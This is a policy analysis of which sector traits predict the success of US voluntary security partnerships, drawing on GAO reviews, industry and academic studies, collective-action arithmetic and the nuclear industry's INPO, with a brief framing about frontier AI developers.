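# Which sector characteristics predict the success of voluntary security partnerships, and what they imply for frontier AI

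## What is a voluntary security partnership, and how can anyone tell whether it works?

A voluntary security partnership is a standing arrangement in which firms, usually with government, share security information or adopt protective measures without a legal duty to do so. The United States has relied on such partnerships since 1998 to protect privately owned banks, power grids, pipelines and water systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) cites a 2019 study by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which found that most members preferred voluntary cooperation to legal mandates, though most also keep mandates for some sectors.

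Voluntary security partnerships are usually called "public-private partnerships", a term that covers very different bodies. *Cooperative Models for Effective Public Private Partnerships*, a 2011 guide from the European Union's network security agency, ENISA, drew on evidence from 20 countries and found no common definition. It offers its own: an organised relationship between public and private organisations, with a common scope, defined roles and shared goals. Some countries require firms to join, but ENISA found that even there each member decides what to disclose, because nobody can force a company to reveal a weakness it would rather hide.

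### Why governments ask instead of ordering

Since 2001, US law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government now lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which are branches of the economy such as electricity or finance, and organises security work around them.

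Private firms own most critical infrastructure in the United States. The Government Accountability Office's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2006) put the share at about 85 percent. Twenty years later, the Congressional Research Service said only that firms own "much" of it, which is probably the safer wording.

Private ownership matters more because the damage from a failure often spreads beyond the owner. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire broke out at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas network from collapsing, and carmakers stopped production. The utility paid for its own lost equipment and interrupted business, while other firms and the public bore the other losses. An owner who counts only its own losses will tend to spend less on protection than the public would want.

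A government can close that gap by ordering firms to spend more. In *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63, 1998), President Bill Clinton chose to try voluntary partnership first. Officials needed the owners to assess their own weak points and report attacks, and thought they would do this fully only as willing partners. Clinton therefore told agencies to avoid new regulation and unfunded mandates where feasible, to look to market incentives first, and to keep participation voluntary. Agencies could still regulate, but only "in the face of a material failure of the market" to protect the public. That power is one form of regulatory backstop, meaning existing rules, or a credible prospect of new ones, that apply if voluntary action falls short.

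### The American machinery

PDD-63 assigned each sector a lead agency, the government department that works with it on security. (These are now officially called "sector risk management agencies".) The Treasury covers finance, the Department of Energy covers electricity, oil and gas, and the Environmental Protection Agency covers water. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created in 2002, leads or co-leads 10 of the 16 sectors through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

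Clinton's directive also encouraged industry to build a single national information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, a body run by or for firms that collects and passes on warnings about threats and weaknesses. According to *Public-Private Partnerships for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a history from the Washington think tank CSIS, the national center was never built, and individual sectors set up their own instead. Financial firms set up the first in October 1999, and most of the other ISACs followed in the two years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By July 2025 the ISACs' national council had 24 members. Some ISACs rely on members' fees and others on federal money, which can be withdrawn. In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled funds worth half the budget for the rest of the year of the ISAC that serves state and local governments.

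Sector councils, not ISACs, make policy. Each council brings together owners, operators and associations to represent their sector in security planning with government. DHS promoted these councils from 2006 and meant them to be broader than the ISACs, so any company or association in a sector could join for free. Each has a counterpart council of government agencies.

For almost twenty years the councils met under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a legal framework that exempted them from federal open-meeting rules so that firms could discuss their weaknesses in private. The Trump administration abolished it in March 2025. Industry representatives said that their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive matters with government, Smart Cities Dive reported. DHS unveiled a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, at the end of June 2026. It runs for renewable two-year terms and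 allows sector, cross-sector and regional councils, as well as industry councils for businesses that span several sectors. A former CISA official, writing in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, thought the biggest change was that CISA must now approve the members and leaders of sector councils, which used to organise and govern themselves. The water sector's ISAC worried that the new system lacks the old one's liability protections, in WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026). A separate 2015 law that shields firms when they share threat information is due to lapse on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

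### How one warning travels

Suppose a bank discovers that intruders have entered its payment system through a flaw in widely used software. Under the scheme in PDD-63, the bank reports this to the financial ISAC. Analysts there compare the report with others, work out what the attackers did, and remove anything that would identify the bank. They then send a warning to the other member banks, which can look for the same intruders and fix the same flaw.

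They also send it to government. In 1998 it went to a new center at the FBI; today it goes to a federal hub run by CISA. Officials can compare the bank's report with intelligence and police information, remove what is secret, and issue a fuller warning. This goes to the banks and to the ISACs of other sectors, so an electricity company running the same software also hears about it. The bank can also skip the ISAC and talk to government directly, a channel the White House deliberately left open.

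None of this happens automatically. The first bank may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers. Removing names is meant to reduce that fear, and ENISA found at least one partnership that cited anonymity as the main reason for its success. The other banks may read the warning and do nothing. They also benefit from the first bank's candour even if they never report anything themselves, which economists call free riding.

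### What partnerships do, from cheap to expensive

Passing on warnings is one of four things a partnership may do, and a sector can be good at one of them and very bad at another.

Warnings cost the least money. A firm needs some staff time and perhaps a membership fee. Receiving a warning costs almost nothing, but a firm that sends one exposes a weakness and risks legal or commercial trouble.

Planning and exercising together takes more staff time than sharing information, but it may be easier to start. Firms and officials rehearse their response to an attack or a blackout and agree who will call whom. Nobody has to admit a real failure, and participants have something to show their managers afterward. Manuel Suter, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told CSIS that information sharing is "too abstract" and that joint exercises are easier to sell.

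Common practices demand still more of members, because a firm that takes a standard seriously has to change how it works. US pipeline operators spent years developing voluntary cybersecurity standards with the Transportation Security Administration, which could have regulated them but chose not to. ENISA describes a partnership that worked on vulnerabilities until its members had adopted standards and handling them had become routine, then turned to incident reporting.

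The most expensive request is that a firm spend more on protection, such as backup equipment, spare capacity or guards, than its own business justifies. It is also the only one of the four that directly addresses the gap between private and public losses in the Michigan fire. There is reason to doubt that talk alone will achieve it. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2011 study which found that a company's own cost-benefit analysis influenced such investment more than anything else, and that many owners believed government would or should cover the wider social costs of a terrorist attack. A good warning may lead a firm to spend more by raising its estimate of its own risk, but it does not make the firm pay to reduce the risk to others.

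### A ladder of success measures

Whether a partnership "works" therefore depends on what one expects of it. There are at least five things an observer could check, each more demanding than the one before:

1. A body exists.
2. Firms join it.
3. Members contribute information or effort.
4. Others act on what they receive.
5. Harm falls, meaning fewer or less damaging incidents than there would otherwise have been.

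Most of the available evidence sits on the lower rungs.

It is easy to verify that a sector has a partnership body, but this is weak evidence that the partnership works. In July 2006, GAO reported that the food industry had an ISAC and the nuclear industry did not. Yet the same report described the nuclear sector as having a long history of collaboration, while the food ISAC closed in 2008 because it had failed to attract active users.

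Membership is a better sign, but the Congressional Research Service found no comprehensive data on how far firms take part in the sector councils. Members may also contribute little or nothing. People who run European partnerships complained to ENISA about "lurkers", and one partnership expelled six members for not contributing. Contributions such as reports filed or exercises attended are fairly easy to count, but a raw count would give more weight to a hundred stale alerts than to one useful one.

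Finding out whether participants act on what they receive requires following up with them, which has rarely been done. GAO told Congress in 2014 that DHS did not systematically collect data on whether firms improved their security after DHS surveyed their facilities. In 2023, GAO found that only one lead agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, had procedures to track and assess the effectiveness of its own efforts.

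Everyone wants a partnership to reduce harm, but that is the hardest result to demonstrate, because a quiet year may be due to good defences or to a lack of attacks. The classic example is the "millennium bug", a flaw that left older computers unable to tell 2000 from 1900. Government and industry worked together to fix it, at a cost of more than $100 billion in the United States alone, and 1 January 2000 passed almost without incident. CSIS treats this as a model of successful partnership, but leaves open whether the work prevented serious failures or much of the money was wasted.

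The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2026 that rigorous studies of how well the US partnerships work are "scarce". When reviewers call a sector's partnership strong, they usually mean that its firms joined and took part, which doesn't show that the sector became safer.

### Four candidate explanations

Reviewers who compare sectors have come back repeatedly to four traits.

- **Few and similar firms.** If a few firms hold most of a sector's business (concentration) and run similar operations (homogeneity), fewer parties have to agree, and a warning from one is more likely to be useful to the rest.
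- **Existing regulation.** Firms that have dealt with a regulator for years already know the officials and each other, and they can expect more rules if they do nothing.
- **A shared threat.** An attacker who endangers most firms in the sector, or an incident at one firm that would harm the others, gives each of them a selfish reason to help.
- **An established trade association.** Where firms already have an organisation with staff and regular meetings, a partnership can start from there.

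These questions became practical for frontier AI developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, in July 2026. That month, the White House set up a group for leading AI developers and the operators of essential services to share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The developers also have to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who stole them could run the model.

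## Which sectors' partnerships have reviewers judged strong, and what reasons did they give?

2006 is a good year for comparing sectors because DHS asked all of them to do the same things. Its national plan, published that June, required each of the 17 sectors then on the federal list to have a council of government agencies and, if the sector's owners were willing, a corresponding sector council. Each sector also had to submit a security plan to DHS by the end of December. Some sectors had done much of this years earlier, while in others the owners had never worked together.

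GAO studied their progress from October 2005 to August 2006. Its staff held structured interviews with the lead agencies for all 17 sectors, the leaders of the 14 sector councils that then existed, and a representative of a separate council for railways. They asked how far each council and plan had progressed, and what had helped or hindered it. The answers did not necessarily reflect the views of the councils' members.

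### Nuclear power at one end, healthcare at the other

GAO contrasted nuclear power most sharply with healthcare. It described the nuclear sector as homogeneous and long used to collaboration, and the healthcare sector as diverse and hard to organise.

By August 2006, the nuclear sector expected to finish its plan ahead of the deadline. It had a head start because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already given the industry clear guidelines on security and responding to threats. Nuclear companies may therefore be similar partly because one regulator makes the same demands of all of them.

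Healthcare had no such starting point. Officials counted more than 6,500 hospitals, 492,000 outpatient facilities and nearly 70,000 nursing and residential homes, most of which had little to do with each other from day to day. The sector's leaders started a council in 2003 and had to reorganise it in 2006 because they could not assemble a group of owners everyone accepted as representative.

The healthcare sector's size was only part of its difficulty. An official at the Department of Health and Human Services told GAO that most members had few strong and lasting incentives to work together on security. Some drug companies ran vigorous security programmes, but these served business aims such as preventing industrial espionage and did not apply to the rest of the sector. On this account, healthcare would have struggled even with far fewer members, because hospitals and drug companies were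 trying to solve different problems.

The commercial facilities sector, which covers stadiums, casinos, office buildings, hotels and shops, had a similar difficulty. It had not functioned as a sector before DHS's plan. Its council divided its more than 200 representatives into eight subcouncils so that they could organise meaningfully. In May 2006 the sector had only an outline of its security plan.

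Transport was the only sector with private owners but no sector council. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration blamed the sector's mix of industries, which range from aviation to shipping to trucking. However, the separate industries had organised well before then. Railways had an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) by May 2002, and public transit, maritime and highway operators each had one by March 2003. Railways also had their own council.

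Transport was therefore judged poorly partly because of how the government defined the sector. If officials had listed railways as a separate sector, it would probably have counted as one of the early successes. The policy scholar Chris Koski wrote in *Committed to Protection?* that in many cases the members of the national partnership have nothing in common except that DHS has designated them "critical infrastructure".

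### Starting early did not make a sector strong

Ten of the 17 sectors had formed at least one of their two councils before DHS drafted the national plan. They told GAO they had seen a need to work together on risks that could cost them money. The formation dates do not support treating these ten as the strong sectors.

GAO did not name the ten, but it published when each council was formed. Exactly ten sectors had a council by February 2005, when DHS issued an interim version of its plan. They include finance, energy and nuclear power, as one would expect, but also healthcare, emergency services, and food and agriculture. The food sector council was formed in June 2004, three months before the nuclear one.

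Telecommunications and information technology (IT) were among the seven latecomers, yet GAO described the telecommunications council, formed in May 2005, as one of the more mature. Phone companies, electricity suppliers and IT firms had a history of working together to keep services running through disruptions, and the new council formalized that cooperation.

A council's activities were a better guide. The finance council was working out how to test whether the financial system could keep running through a disaster, and promoting standards for doing so. The government council for commercial facilities was still agreeing on a charter and finding out which issues mattered to the sector.

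### What the participants credited

GAO also counted how many councils named each factor that helped or hindered them. The government column below is out of 17, and the sector column is out of 15 because it includes the railways.

| Factor | Effect | Government councils | Sector councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors paid by DHS | Helped form councils | 13 | 5 |
| Earlier working relationships | Helped write plans | 13 | 10 |
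| Help from DHS officials or contractors | Helped write plans | 7 | 5 |
| Difficulty working with DHS | Hindered forming councils | 3 | 8 |
| Reluctance to share sensitive information | Hindered forming councils | 6 | 5 |
| No earlier working relationships | Hindered forming councils | 4 | 4 |
| Waiting for the final national plan | Hindered writing plans | 6 | 6 |
| Very different members | Hindered writing plans | 3 | 5 |

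Participants from three sectors said that earlier relationships with the federal government helped their partnerships. Those from finance and nuclear power linked these relationships to regulation, saying that their industries were already used to dealing with the government on many issues. A water representative credited decades of work with the Environmental Protection Agency.

The evidence on member diversity is less clear. Only eight of the 32 councils said that having very different members had made their plan harder to write. Eleven said DHS was an obstacle to forming their council, citing high staff turnover, shifting priorities and officials who did not understand how their sector worked. GAO's report has "sectors' characteristics" in its title, but councils complained at least as often about the government's conduct.

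Two of the helping factors do little to explain why some sectors did better than others. One is recognising the need to share information, which representatives from 15 of the 17 sectors said had helped them form councils. Almost every sector had this advantage, including the weak ones.

Between 2004 and 2006, DHS had contracts worth about $24 million with four main contractors, who arranged meetings, took minutes, advised on governance and helped to draft plans, among other work. This support probably made sectors look more alike than they were, since a council whose members put in little effort could still meet on schedule and produce documents.

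### The follow-up in 2007

GAO examined the subject again in July 2007, after the sectors had submitted their plans. Its staff again interviewed representatives of all 32 councils, and this time they also checked nine of the 17 draft plans against a list of 40 requirements. They chose the nine to cover both diverse and uniform sectors, with long and short histories of working together.

The new evidence mostly supported the earlier ranking. The finance and energy plans contained most of what DHS had asked for, and the healthcare plan was less developed. DHS officials attributed the gap to "maturity", meaning that some sectors had worked together and with government before. They also counted food as less mature, although its plan was not among the nine GAO checked. Food representatives said they had struggled to write one document for 2 million farms, 1 million restaurants and 150,000 meat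 processing plants. They had submitted two plans and intended to spend the rest of 2007 combining them.

Some failings had nothing to do with maturity. DHS had told sectors to describe how they would encourage owners to assess their own risks voluntarily. Eight of the nine plans did not, so at least one of the two model sectors, finance and energy, must have left it out. This was a serious gap because many of these industries were unregulated and the government had to rely on owners to act by choice. The water sector's plan was the only one to cover physical sites, staff and computer systems alike.

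The interviews also showed that a council's opinion of the process was a poor indicator of the council's strength. Ten councils found the plans useful and eight did not. The dissatisfied group included nuclear power and water, two of the best organised sectors, whose representatives said they had been doing this work for decades and learned nothing new. Representatives of railways, shipping and aviation also complained that the government had written the plan for transport, which had been the slowest sector to organise, with little help from them.

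By 2007 every sector with private owners had a council, but this had not obviously made people more willing to share information. Eleven councils had reported reluctance to share sensitive information in 2006, and in 2007 eleven reported continuing difficulty sharing information between firms and government. Six of those eleven doubted the tools DHS had built for this, and DHS officials admitted that the department's main information network lacked features they had promised, including the level of security some sectors expected.

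Trust was also less permanent than words like "maturity" suggest. Councils in six sectors feared that their good relations with DHS would not survive further staff changes. Nine of the 32 councils said that existing relationships had helped them, while seven sector councils had trouble recruiting or keeping members. Even in finance, which has a long history of cooperation, smaller firms could not spare the time to take part.

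### The industry's own account

The National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Strategic Assessment* (2008) explains more fully why sector traits matter. Executives from the industries concerned wrote it for a committee that advises the president. Their study group held 38 one-hour interviews with senior people in business and government, reviewed more than 30 earlier studies, and met 15 leaders of the sector councils. A panel of chief executives and other senior managers then discussed the findings in monthly calls.

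Reviewers first pointed to how similar companies' operations are within a sector. Electricity companies have fairly uniform operations, and so do dam operators, whereas a theme park and an office block have much less in common. This uniformity makes it easier for companies to agree on what to protect first.

The number and size of firms also mattered. A small number of large companies owned all 104 US nuclear reactors, and the executives thought that a few well-resourced companies could often make joint decisions more simply. Emergency services, by contrast, had many small organisations spread across the country. Location mattered too, because financial firms and oil and gas companies tend to cluster in certain regions, where their people can meet easily.

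The remaining traits concern motive and experience more than structure:

- Chemical and nuclear companies already had a strong safety culture, because an accident could release dangerous material to the public.
- Finance, energy and IT companies faced routine attacks on their computer systems, so they had large security teams that could see the value of common solutions.
- Electricity, communications and IT companies depend on connected networks, where one firm's failure can spread to others. Electricity companies set up a joint reliability body after a blackout across the Northeast in 1965.
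- Finance and energy companies had worked with government for years, through regulation or joint research, and adapted quickly to the new councils.

On this basis, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council placed finance, chemicals and energy among the sectors that had progressed fastest. It noted an argument that emergency services and commercial facilities were "related communities" with a common need for protection rather than true industrial sectors. It also reported that some sector councils had been slow to form and a few were largely inactive, but did not name them in that summary.

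Having few firms in an industry may make agreement easier once they meet, but it may also make meeting riskier. Several companies from fairly concentrated industries told the study group that they were reluctant to meet their competitors because they feared breaking antitrust law. When a few rivals control a market, a private meeting between them can look like a cartel. The executives thought that government could help by attending as a neutral party.

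The executives also acknowledged that business leaders' motives change. In a crisis, leaders take part to protect their staff, customers and assets. In quiet periods their interest may fade, or shift towards shaping national policy and "minimizing regulatory influences", so high attendance at a council does not always reflect concern about security.

Who wrote the study affects how much weight to give its main conclusion, that the partnership had succeeded and should continue. It was written by people from companies that would have borne the cost of any new rules, and it called a non-regulatory approach preferable and regulation less effective. The head of the study group was vice chairman of Constellation Energy, which had a nuclear business. Staff from two contractors, Energetics and SRA International, helped with the study, and DHS was also paying both firms to support the partnership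 under review.

The executives' evidence of success consists mainly of things that sectors did. Financial firms took part in a three-week exercise to prepare for a pandemic. Nuclear companies worked with government teams to look for weak spots at every power plant. Energy companies and government laboratories tested control systems and fixed flaws in them. The last example comes closest to showing that risk fell, but the executives did not compare it with what companies would have done on their own.

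The passage on sector traits deserves more trust than the overall verdict, because the authors had less to gain from ranking sectors than from heading off regulation. Some of it even conflicts with their preferences. They listed a history of regulation among the things that help a partnership. They also praised the water sector for agreeing on security measures with the Environmental Protection Agency and "thereby avoiding contentious regulations", which suggests that the prospect of regulation helped produce the agreement.

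### Threat and pressure

Academic researchers ranked the causes differently. In *An Improvised Patchwork*, Atkins and Lawson (2021) studied how well the government's partnerships had protected critical infrastructure from cyberattack. They interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior managers in depth and read public documents. Both had worked in government, Atkins on national cyber policy as an Air Force officer and Lawson at the White House and the customs agency.

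Reviewers found considerable variation between sectors, and the two main predictors of success were the nature of the cyber threat to firms' operations and the regulatory pressure on firms.

The first of these depends on whether an attack would interfere with the firm's work, not on a general sense of danger. In the plans that GAO reviewed in 2007, the energy sector put heavy emphasis on cybersecurity because companies use computers to monitor and control the energy supply. The monuments sector gave it little attention because a landmark stays standing and open if its computers fail. An energy company would probably need little persuasion to invest in cybersecurity and to want warnings from its peers.

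The second predictor gives regulation a different role from the one GAO's interviewees described. They said that regulation had introduced the parties to each other, which made later cooperation easy, whereas Atkins and Lawson emphasised pressure. Both explanations can be true. If familiarity is what matters, a friendly agency with no power to punish anyone could secure cooperation, given enough time. But if firms cooperate mainly because of pressure, years of friendly meetings would achieve little unless firms believed that rules might follow.

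The two main predictors do not include the number and similarity of firms, which stood out in the earlier reviews. Atkins and Lawson did advise governments to consider a sector's size and complexity, and its long-standing relationships with business. They also found that the nature of competition within an industry affects the results. The 2008 executives had cited a survey in which more than half of 213 senior managers saw excellent security as a significant competitive advantage. A company that competes on security has some reason to keep its methods private.

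Atkins and Lawson, like the councils that complained about DHS, thought that a partnership's success also depends on the government agency. Lead agencies did better if they had a strong history with their sector, knew about cybersecurity and had resources to offer. Trust usually began with personal relationships and grew through repeated dealings, which fits the councils' expectation that staff turnover would do damage.

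Applying Atkins and Lawson's findings to voluntary partnerships takes some care, because they were explaining the success of a whole policy, which combined voluntary cooperation with varying amounts of regulation. If a regulator pushes companies into better security, the policy has worked, but the voluntary part may have contributed little. They also looked only at cybersecurity, whereas the 2006 and 2008 reviews covered bombs, storms and pandemics as well, and a sector could organise well against one kind of danger but badly against another.

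### Doubts about the whole partnership

Koski was more pessimistic in a later article, "Does a partnership need partners?". According to Intersector's *Research to Practice*, a summary for practitioners, he analysed 77 GAO reports from 1998 to 2011. He looked at how the government had structured the partnership, whether members shared its goals, how they carried out those goals and whether anyone monitored the results.

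He found several reasons to doubt that the partnership had succeeded so far. The government kept changing its definition of critical infrastructure. DHS encouraged members to assess and reduce their risks but gave them no specific tasks and had no system for monitoring performance. The departments of Defense and Energy were also at times unwilling to report their own weaknesses to other partners, because they believed only they had the expertise to fix them.

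These problems affected the whole partnership, so they do not explain why finance did better than healthcare, but they do mean that finance looks good against a lower standard. Koski's work is not a fully independent check on GAO's conclusions, because he relied on GAO's reports for evidence. He agreed with GAO's interviewees that partners who have worked together before are more likely to do so again.

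CSIS likewise put more weight on how people run a partnership than on the kind of industry involved. It attributed success to support from senior leaders, leadership within the partnership, good institutional design, clear incentives and good timing. A sector can acquire most of these in a few years, but it cannot easily change how many firms it has.

### Where the verdicts agree and clash

The table below puts the reviewers' judgements side by side. The last column gives an overall reading of them.

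| Sector | Traits | Verdicts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Long regulated; under constant cyberattack; many kinds of firm | GAO: mature council, full plan. National Infrastructure Advisory Council: among the most advanced. CSIS: a lasting success | Strong |
| Nuclear power | A few large owners; uniform operations; closely regulated | GAO: long history of collaboration. National Infrastructure Advisory Council: strong security, decisions simpler | Strong |
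| Energy | Connected networks; long work with its lead agency | GAO: full plan. National Infrastructure Advisory Council: among the most advanced | Strong |
| Chemicals | Dangerous materials; strong safety culture | GAO: plan ahead of schedule. National Infrastructure Advisory Council: among the most advanced | Strong |
| Water | Tens of thousands of operators; decades with one agency | GAO: only plan to cover all types of asset. National Infrastructure Advisory Council: a success story | Strong |
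| Communications | Connected networks; long work with government | GAO: mature council. GAO: plan left out staff. National Infrastructure Advisory Council: productive for 25 years | Strong |
| IT | Under constant cyberattack; connected networks | GAO: late council. CSIS: a lasting success | Mixed |
| Emergency services | Many small, scattered organisations | GAO: early council. National Infrastructure Advisory Council: hard to coordinate nationally | Mixed |
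| Food and agriculture | Millions of farms and restaurants; very varied | GAO: early council. GAO: could not agree on a single plan | Weak |
| Healthcare | Hundreds of thousands of varied providers; few joint incentives | GAO: council reorganised, membership in dispute. GAO: less developed plan | Weak |
| Commercial facilities | Unrelated businesses; no history with government | GAO: still getting organised. National Infrastructure Advisory Council: arguably not a true sector | Weak |
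| Transport | Several separate industries | GAO: no council in 2006. GAO: three industries disowned the plan | Weak |

Reviewers agree most about finance. Atkins and Lawson also noted its reputation as one of the most successful sectors in *Cooperation amidst competition*, a separate study of finance. The sector includes banks, insurers, pension funds and mutual funds of every size, so it does not fit the picture of a few similar firms. But it has a long history with regulators and faces persistent attackers.

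Reviewers repeatedly praised the water sector, even though it had more than 53,000 community water systems and 16,000 public treatment works. Its operators do similar work and had dealt with the same federal agency for decades. Healthcare and food also have huge numbers of members, but those members do very different work. This suggests that similarity among members matters more than having few of them, though water's long relationship with its regulator may also have helped.

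CSIS named IT, alongside finance, as one of the few ongoing partnerships to have found a lasting model, even though the IT sector combines hardware makers, software developers and internet companies and was late to form a council under DHS's plan. The most obvious explanation is that IT companies face constant attacks and depend on shared networks, which fits Atkins and Lawson's emphasis on threats to a firm's operations.

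Nuclear power is the example reviewers like best, but it is the least useful for identifying which trait matters. It has few firms, uniform plants, a strict regulator and a strong fear of accidents, so any of the explanations would have predicted its success.

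## Do partnerships work better when there are few firms?

Economists have long had a reason to expect a few firms to cooperate better than many. In 1965 the American economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, and that large groups fail more often than small ones. In *collective action*, an encyclopedia entry restating the argument, Olson (2008) explains that in a large group everyone gains from a common effort whether or not they help, and nobody can secure the gain alone.

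### The arithmetic of small groups

Suppose a firm can pay to test software that its whole sector uses. The test costs 10 and brings the sector a total benefit of 60, however many firms share the benefit.

If the sector has four equal firms, each gains 15. Any one of them could pay the full 10 for the test and still come out 5 ahead, so it has a reason to pay even if the others contribute nothing. If the sector has sixty equal firms, each gains 1. None of them will spend 10 to get 1, although the sector would be 50 better off. If one of the sixty firms instead has 30 percent of the business, and so 30 percent of the benefit, it gains 18 and pays for the test.

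In general, a firm will pay alone if its share of the benefit exceeds the cost divided by the total benefit. In this example the threshold is one sixth, so a firm would pay if it were one of five equal firms but not if it were one of seven. The number of firms matters here mainly because it limits how large the biggest share can be. Even in a sector with thousands of firms, one would pay alone if its share were large enough.

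Olson thought that small groups do better than large ones, but a small group can still do badly. If the four equal firms could buy a second test that cost 10 and brought the sector 30, each would gain only 7.5, so none would buy it and the sector would forgo a net gain of 20. Even with the first test, the firm that pays keeps 5 while the others keep 15 each, so all four may wait for a rival to pay.

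Unequal groups have a different problem. The firm with 30 percent of the business spends 10, while the other 59 firms pay nothing and share a benefit of 42. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He also thought that small groups could make members contribute through selective incentives, which reward only those who help or penalize only those who don't.

### Why warnings are different

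This arithmetic applies well to things that somebody has to pay for, such as a software test or the staff of an ISAC, but much less well to warnings. A bank that has found intruders in its own systems already has the information it would put in a warning, so sharing that information doesn't make the bank any safer, however many other banks there are.

A firm that shares a warning can still use it for its own defence. But sharing is risky, and the main benefit to the firm is the warnings that others send in return. If it can get those without reporting its own problems, it has little reason to report them. The exchange therefore depends on members noticing who withholds information.

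Suppose that keeping quiet about one incident saves a firm 10 in embarrassment and legal fees. If the other members find out, they exclude it for good, and it loses warnings worth 5 in every later period. Firms care somewhat less about the future than the present, so count each period's loss at 0.9 times the value of the one before. The total loss from exclusion is then:

5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 5 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45

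By not sharing, the firm saves 10 for certain but loses 45 if it is noticed. Sharing is the better choice if the chance of being noticed is above about 22 percent (10/45).

That threshold is fairly low, but it rises quickly when the assumptions change. If firms are more impatient, with a discount factor of 0.7, a firm loses about 11.7 from exclusion, and the chance of being noticed has to exceed 86 percent. If instead the warnings are worth only 1 per period, a firm loses 9 from exclusion and would keep quiet even if it were certain to be caught.

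Having few firms probably also makes it easier to notice when one withholds information. If one attacker targets five companies and four report it, people will ask about the fifth. With thousands of members, people usually can't tell whether a silent firm is withholding something or has nothing to report. A sector can also expose withholding by sending in inspectors, as the nuclear industry did.

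### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the US nuclear industry to police itself as well as accept strict government rules. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that sets standards for running plants and checks whether its members meet them. INPO deals with accidents rather than attackers, so it is not strictly a security partnership, but in few other industries have firms gone as far in inspecting each other.

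In *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history of the early years of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), Joseph Rees judged self-regulation a surprising success. INPO keeps its findings confidential, so he worked from documents held by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility subject to freedom-of-information requests. As the book's title suggests, much of the explanation is that, after Three Mile Island, utilities believed another bad accident anywhere could ruin all of them. The owner of a well-run plant therefore had a large stake in how the worst one was run.

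The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in its own chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026). Every organisation licensed to build or operate a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO, which currently has 22 members. INPO teams visit each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review, which has historically taken 18 to 25 experts, and a smaller visit. They examine areas such as maintenance and fire protection, and watch operators handle simulated emergencies. Many of the reviewers work for other members. INPO expected the industry to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

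At the end of each review, the team meets the utility's chief executive in person to give a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Members also send operating data every month to INPO, whose staff look for early signs of decline between visits.

Only the industry and its insurer see the grades, but they matter within the industry. INPO's president has traditionally read out every plant's grade to the chief executives in a closed session at an annual conference, and anyone whose plant received a 4 has had to explain it on the spot. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that executives must attend the meeting on plant evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the publication that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal units.

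If embarrassment does not work, INPO can approach the member's board of directors and, as a last step, suspend its membership. Suspension is a serious threat because, although membership is legally voluntary, a company without it could lose its property insurance. Plant owners insure their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they own. The insurer requires them to be active INPO members or to show that they have arranged equivalent oversight. Three decades after INPO's founding, no owner had tried to arrange oversight elsewhere. Owners have also authorised INPO to send the insurer their evaluation reports, and they pay higher premiums for plants with poor grades.

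A company that can pass its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argued that insurers are most likely to overcome this problem with catastrophic accidents, where ordinary market pressure is weak and companies tend to be overconfident. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the nuclear arrangement fits it well because each owner has a share in the insurer that would pay for the others' mistakes.

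The first real test of INPO's authority came at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant in Pennsylvania. From late 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, including staff asleep on the job. Letters and further visits achieved little, and in 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut. When the company proposed a plan for restarting, INPO convened a panel of industry executives, which condemned the plan, and several of the company's leaders lost their jobs in 1988. Other utilities concluded that INPO had real power. However, the process took more than three years, and the regulator, not INPO, closed the plant.

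In terms of the earlier example, INPO makes being noticed almost certain and exclusion very damaging. Having few members makes this easier, since 22 chief executives can fit in one room and remember each other's grades. But about 45 companies operated US reactors in the mid-1990s, before a wave of mergers, and INPO had established itself well before then, so the industry managed to police itself with at least twice as many operators as it has now.

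Funding may matter as much as the number of firms. INPO has an annual budget of about $110 million, or roughly $5 million per member, and most of it comes from dues. It employs about 375 people, including staff on loan from utilities. Most sectors could not afford anything similar.

Plants have become more reliable. INPO reports that the typical US plant can now generate more than 93 percent of its maximum output over time, and that emergency shutdowns reached record lows before rising again in late 2023. INPO's contribution is harder to determine, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators had commercial reasons to keep their plants running. INPO has also had failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still placed the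 plant in its top category. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused both INPO and the regulator of not being sceptical enough in their inspections, and has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

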